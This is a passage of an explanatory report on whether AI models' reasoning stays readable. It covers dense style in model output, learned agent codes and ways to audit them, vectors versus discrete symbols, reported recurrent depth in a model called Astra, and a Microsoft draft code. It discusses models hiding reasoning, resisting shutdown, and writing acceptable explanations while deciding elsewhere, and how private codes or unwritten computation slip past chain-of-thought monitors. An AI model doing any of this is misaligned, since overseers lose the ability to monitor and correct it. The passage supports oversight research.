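- rare combinations of words.

The study covered chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models. All nine recent models used rare word combinations more often than human writers did, and more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs for human or animal actions. Most also put related words farther apart, used more stacked nouns and, in conversation, used more clauses without "that" or "which".

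The researchers used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back, to see whether the subject matter required this style. Most of the difficult features became less common, which suggests that the models could have expressed the same content more simply. This alone is weak evidence, because translation tends to make any text more conventional. But text from older Llama models and from a version of the open model Olmo without further training changed much less. Text from the version of Olmo that had learned to reason changed as much as text from the newest models.

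The same method would not correct a changed sense. A translator that turned "clean null" into "empty result" would produce simpler English with the wrong meaning. Some phrases that look like changed senses are ordinary jargon. When one Claude model wrote that "every behavioral test was verified red", "red" was probably programmers' slang for a failing test.

Clark and colleagues suggest that training for mathematics and code rewards short, correct answers, whether or not people can easily read them. To test part of this idea, they trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Each sentence had a longer and a shorter form, such as with or without an optional "that". Both forms were correct, and people use both, depending on the context.

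Without a length penalty, different runs settled on different forms. With any length penalty, and no second term to keep the model close to its original behaviour, the model omitted the optional "that" more than 98% of the time. It also omitted "that" in constructions it had not seen in training. Adding the second term made the shift more gradual. The preference for brevity spread to only one of four unrelated kinds of sentence, and only without the second term.

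The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without any instruction to write densely, but the researchers could not observe how the large commercial models were trained, so they can't tell whether the same thing happened there. They also didn't measure how well people understood the texts, so the evidence that these features make texts harder to understand comes from earlier studies.

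The style can improve from one model to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and in eight of those 19 the margins of error did not overlap.

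## Making learned codes easier to read, and what it costs

Developers can make a code more readable by changing how the system learns it. Penalizing vocabulary use removes synonyms, but a strong penalty can create homonyms. Other methods keep the synonyms but make them easier to group, or limit what the system can convey by choosing between them.

### Giving each symbol a position

In most signalling games, the receiver gets each symbol as a list of zeros with a single 1. With four symbols, symbol 3 is (0, 0, 1, 0) and symbol 4 is (0, 0, 0, 1). Every pair of symbols is equally far apart, so the receiver can't tell from their form which ones are alike.

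In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) gave each symbol a learned position instead:

1. The sender picks one symbol from a fixed list.
2. It looks up that symbol's vector in a learned table and sends the vector.
3. The channel may add random noise to each number in the vector.
4. The receiver acts on what arrives, and training adjusts the table along with the networks.

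The code is still discrete, because the sender can emit only the vectors in the table. The researchers tested it on games in which the sender sees which landmark is the target and the receiver has to move there. The reward is lower the farther the receiver ends up from the target, so the figures below are negative, and those closer to zero are better:

| Landmarks | Noise | Numbers per message | Learned vectors | Standard symbols |
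|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, equally common | 0.9 | 9 | −124 | −201 |
| Three, one of them rare | 0.9 | 9 | −100 | −136 |
| Nine, in three clusters | none | 3 | −60 | −96 |
| Nine, in three clusters | none | 9 | −65 | −66 |
| Nine, in three clusters | 0.5 | 9 | −100 | −132 |

The learned positions made almost no difference with nine numbers per message and no noise. With three numbers, the standard method allows only three symbols, too few for nine landmarks. When there was noise, the vectors for landmarks in the same cluster moved close together, which left more space between clusters. A damaged message was then more likely to send the receiver to a neighbour of the target than to the other side of the map.

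This method makes synonyms easier to find but doesn't remove them, because nothing in it penalises extra symbols. An auditor can start with the closest vectors instead of testing every pair, just as image generators can predict a cluster of similar codebook entries first. Tucker and colleagues found that people could interpret unlabelled messages better with learned vectors than with standard symbols.

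However, the distance between two vectors reflects how much confusing them hurts performance in training, which depends partly on how often they occur. In the second row of the table, two landmarks were each the target 49% of the time and the third only 2%, and the learned vectors protected the common ones more. A rare symbol could therefore end up near a common one with a different meaning. In the payment example, "the customer has approved this payment" might be close to "the customer has approved payments like this before" if confusing the two was seldom penalized in training. An auditor should use distance to choose which pairs to test, and run the substitution test before merging any of them.

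### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, limits how much the symbols reveal rather than how many there are. In 2022, Tucker and other colleagues adapted it to agents that also have a task to perform. In outline, training maximises

a × U + b × I(M; Y) − c × I(S; M).

Here U is the average payoff, or usefulness. S is everything the sender observes, M is the symbol, and Y is whatever the designers want the receiver to learn about S. The second term rewards informativeness and the third penalises complexity. The designers choose the weights a, b and c.

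For example, suppose that the ball in the cup game is red or blue equally often, and that only the cup matters. The sender then observes 3 bits, of which 2 are relevant. With a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.5, four possible codes get these scores:

| Code | Success | Informativeness | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol per cup | 100% | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2.0 |
| Two symbols per cup, chosen at random | 100% | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2.0 |
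| Two symbols per cup, chosen by colour | 100% | 2 bits | 3 bits | 1.5 |
| One symbol for north or south, another for east or west | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.0 |

The first two codes tie, so the bottleneck doesn't remove synonyms that the sender chooses at random. But it does penalise the third code, in which the choice between apparent synonyms reveals the colour. A sender can avoid that penalty by dropping one of the two symbols or ignoring the colour when choosing between them. Either way, an auditor can merge the two symbols without losing information.

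Designers who also want to remove the synonyms can penalise the entropy of the symbols, H(M), instead of I(S; M). H(M) is 2 bits for the first code and 3 bits for the second. This method is called the deterministic information bottleneck, and it works much like a penalty on vocabulary use.

The weights must be chosen carefully. If c is 2, the first code's score falls to −1, below the ambiguous code's −0.5. A sender that always emits the same symbol scores higher than both, at 0.25, because the receiver still finds the ball a quarter of the time by guessing.

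The choice of Y matters just as much. If the designers also want the receiver to know the colour, the informativeness of the third code rises to 3 bits and its score to 2.5, making it the best of the four. Designers can specify what the receiver needs to know in a game, but this is much harder for a language model's reasoning, where the relevant facts are intermediate results that nobody has listed. A penalty on the printed symbols also wouldn't stop the hidden states at their positions from carrying other information.

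### Words that people and models share

Neither method gives a symbol a name that a person would understand. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes that people and models develop new words together. Hewitt later tested this idea in the experiments on teaching Gemma new words.

Hewitt and his co-authors start from the premise that people and models divide the world into different concepts, so an existing word describes a model's concept only roughly. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single value inside a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and his co-authors would label its concept "sentimentₘ", with the M standing for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

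A useful new word also must be neither too specific nor too general. People would hardly ever need a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, while a word as broad as "thing" conveys almost nothing.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that systems with superhuman abilities are likely to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, in reply to the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts without any help. They mention the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts in the board game Go and rests on a concept people have yet to understand. People may still be able to learn such concepts. Other researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all world title holders.

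Another objection is that a long description in existing words would be enough. The three authors accept that this may be possible, but argue that it would be cumbersome. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time, and we couldn't form "houseboat". Their concession matters a lot for an auditor, who can still read a code using a dictionary entry that is long but accurate. In the Gemma experiments, even long definitions sometimes failed to reproduce a word's effect, which is a better reason for new words.

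Adding shared words to the vocabulary doesn't remove the synonyms already in it. An auditor who has already grouped codes 3 and 7 could give the group a single name, but the name doesn't help with the grouping. The proposal puts the new words in people's prompts without changing the model's weights. People can then instruct the model more precisely, but the model doesn't have to use the words in its own reasoning. To change how it reasons, developers would have to train it to write in a code that people can read, which may make it less efficient.

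### The measured cost of a designed code

Di Zhang measured such a loss of efficiency in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*. Two agents start in fixed corners of a 5-by-5 grid, and a treasure appears in a random cell. Each agent sees its own position and the treasure but not its partner. They succeed when both stand on the treasure at the same time. They earn 10 points for success and lose 1 point for each step, and a round ends after at most 100 steps.

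At every step, each agent also sends its partner one of four symbols. In the learned version, a small network learns during training which symbol to send. In the designed version, a fixed rule picks the symbol based on which of four quadrants around the sender contains the treasure. Zhang trained new agents for 500 rounds with each version and repeated this ten times. Over the last 100 rounds, agents needed an average of 28.7 steps with the learned code and 43.2 with the designed one, or 50.5% more.

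Zhang's probe identified the sender's situation every time with the designed code, compared with 58% of the time with the learned code (chance was 25%). But the designed code expresses the categories the researcher had in mind, so perfect accuracy was guaranteed. A learned code could clearly convey something else, such as whether the sender has reached the treasure, and still score poorly.

Zhang attributes the extra steps to the agents having to translate their internal states into the alien format of the designed code. This is hard to establish because the task doesn't require communication. An agent that walks straight to the treasure arrives within 8 steps and can wait there for its partner. Two agents that did this and ignored all symbols would need fewer than 6 steps on average, or somewhat more with the random moves that Zhang's training included. Both groups took several times as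 long, so neither had learned the task well. The agents with the designed code may have taken longer only because its symbols disrupted early learning more than the learned ones did.

Some of the figures also conflict. Zhang reports an entropy of 2.6 bits for the learned code's four symbols, but their entropy can't exceed log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Two of the symbols accounted for 77% of use, which lowers the maximum to 1.78 bits.

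The 50% figure is therefore a poor guide to what language models would lose by reasoning readably. Zhang's networks had a single hidden layer of 32 units, and one crude rule represented all the codes that people might design. A language model learns from human text before it learns to reason, so English isn't alien to it in the way that rule was to Zhang's networks. In the tests of Abstract Chain-of-Thought, English reasoning was about as accurate as reasoning in the private vocabulary, and its main drawback was that it used more tokens.

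### Discrete symbols or continuous vectors

Some researchers think reasoning in any kind of symbols is wasteful, because a token leaves out nearly everything the model has just computed.

Tucker and colleagues measured a small loss of this kind. When landmarks could appear anywhere on the map, agents that exchanged unrestricted vectors had a median reward of −97.8, compared with −113.6 for agents that used learned symbols and −111.8 for those that used standard ones. A finite list of symbols can only approximate these positions.

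Larger differences appear in comparisons with text. Scribner cites a July 2026 study in which agents that communicated without words completed tasks four times faster than agents that used text, with 71% to 84% fewer tokens and up to 14.6% higher accuracy. These figures don't show how vectors would compare with a compact learned code, which also saves tokens.

The main argument for discrete symbols is that rounding corrects errors. Suppose a system passes a number through 100 steps, and each step adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors build up to a typical size of 0.1 × √100 = 1. If the system rounds to the nearest whole number after every step, a mistake survives only if a single error is larger than 0.5, or five standard deviations. The chance of even one such error in 100 steps is about 1 in 17,000.

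Rounding helps only while the errors are small compared with the spacing between symbols. If the standard deviation of the errors were 0.3, about one step in ten would round to the wrong number. In a vocabulary full of near-synonyms, the symbols are closer together, so rounding gives the wrong one more often, but each mistake usually matters less.

Discrete symbols also make large mistakes easier to locate. If a model writes "subtract" where it should have written "add", the model or an auditor can change that word and continue from there. An error in a vector may be spread over thousands of numbers, with no clear boundary between the error and the message.

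These arguments apply mainly to long chains of reasoning. Within a single pass through a model's layers, errors have little time to build up, and rounding would mostly discard useful information. Current language models therefore compute with vectors inside each step and write discrete tokens between steps. The practical dispute is over how much a model should compute before it writes something down.

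Discrete symbols also don't have to be English words. A model limited to 500 invented symbols could write at most 9 bits per symbol, and would have to combine symbols to express most ideas. Rounding would still correct its small errors, and an auditor could still count and edit the symbols in its log. But the log would be in an unknown language, so the case for discrete symbols only partly supports readable reasoning.

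### The reports about Astra

In September 2026, reports that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth extended this dispute to a commercial model. Recurrent depth increases the computation between one token and the next without changing Astra's vocabulary. The Information reported that the technique had improved the model's performance, and Hashim explains that it lets developers get more out of a smaller, cheaper model.

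Suppose a problem takes 1,000 calculations, each using the result of the one before. A model that can do 100 of them in one pass needs at least ten passes and has to write something down after each. A model that can do 200 needs only five. The first model has to write down an intermediate result during any part of the problem that takes 150 calculations, but the second may not have to.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". According to Kahn, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied by comparing Astra's depth with GPT-4's and said the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable.

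If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, as he said, the change is no larger than the one in the example. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so his answer doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than the model it replaces. It also doesn't show how much less Astra writes in practice. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI offered no further detail.

Some critics object to any such step, however small, because they want a norm that no company gives up the ability to monitor reasoning for performance, and they fear that one exception would weaken it. In a 2025 paper, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Pachocki, described chains of thought as a "unique" but "fragile" opportunity for safety. They also asked developers to report changes of this kind, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. A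 measurement of how much of Astra's reasoning people can still follow would answer that request better than a figure for depth.

### Whether to require readable reasoning

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models on 14 September 2026. According to Scribner, the draft prohibits models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that it also bars them from hiding their reasoning or resisting shutdown. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

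The effect of that rule depends on what "neuralese" means. If the word covers only vectors, a model could comply while writing in a discrete private vocabulary that nobody can read. If it covers all hidden reasoning, as in Microsoft's later report *AI Safety Can't Wait*, no language model could fully comply, because every model does some computation it never writes down. A rule against recurrent depth would have to apply to developers, because models don't choose their own architecture.

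The main argument for requiring readable reasoning is that such reasoning has already exposed misconduct. OpenAI said in 2025 that reading chains of thought had helped it catch misaligned behaviour while training a new model. Hashim reports that many people think better monitoring could have stopped the Hugging Face break-in much sooner. Without readable reasoning, developers would have to judge a model's intentions from its behaviour alone. A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable also pays for the extra tokens, so rivals that don't can undercut it. A common requirement would help reduce this disadvantage.

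One argument against requiring readable reasoning is that faster and cheaper reasoning benefits users, and people will never read most of the text that models write while they work. In some tasks, people can check the result without knowing how the model found it. For example, a computer can verify a formal proof whether the notes behind it were in English, private symbols or vectors. Readable text also isn't a complete record of a model's reasoning, so requiring it could create false confidence. If training rewarded explanations that people like, a model might learn to write acceptable ones while doing the decisive computation elsewhere.

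The argument about checking results is convincing for a proof but much weaker for an agent with access to other people's computer systems, because the agent can do harm before anyone checks its work. A rule could therefore allow private codes inside a limited calculation but require readable reasons before an agent takes an action that is hard to undo.

A rule could also specify a test instead of a format. For example, it might require developers to publish a dictionary and show that a model behaves the same way when its symbols are replaced with their definitions. A private code with many synonyms could pass if the dictionary covered them all, while English text would fail if the model used words such as "illusions" in senses the dictionary didn't record. The test would need to include rare situations, and it would still miss any reasoning that the model never writes down.
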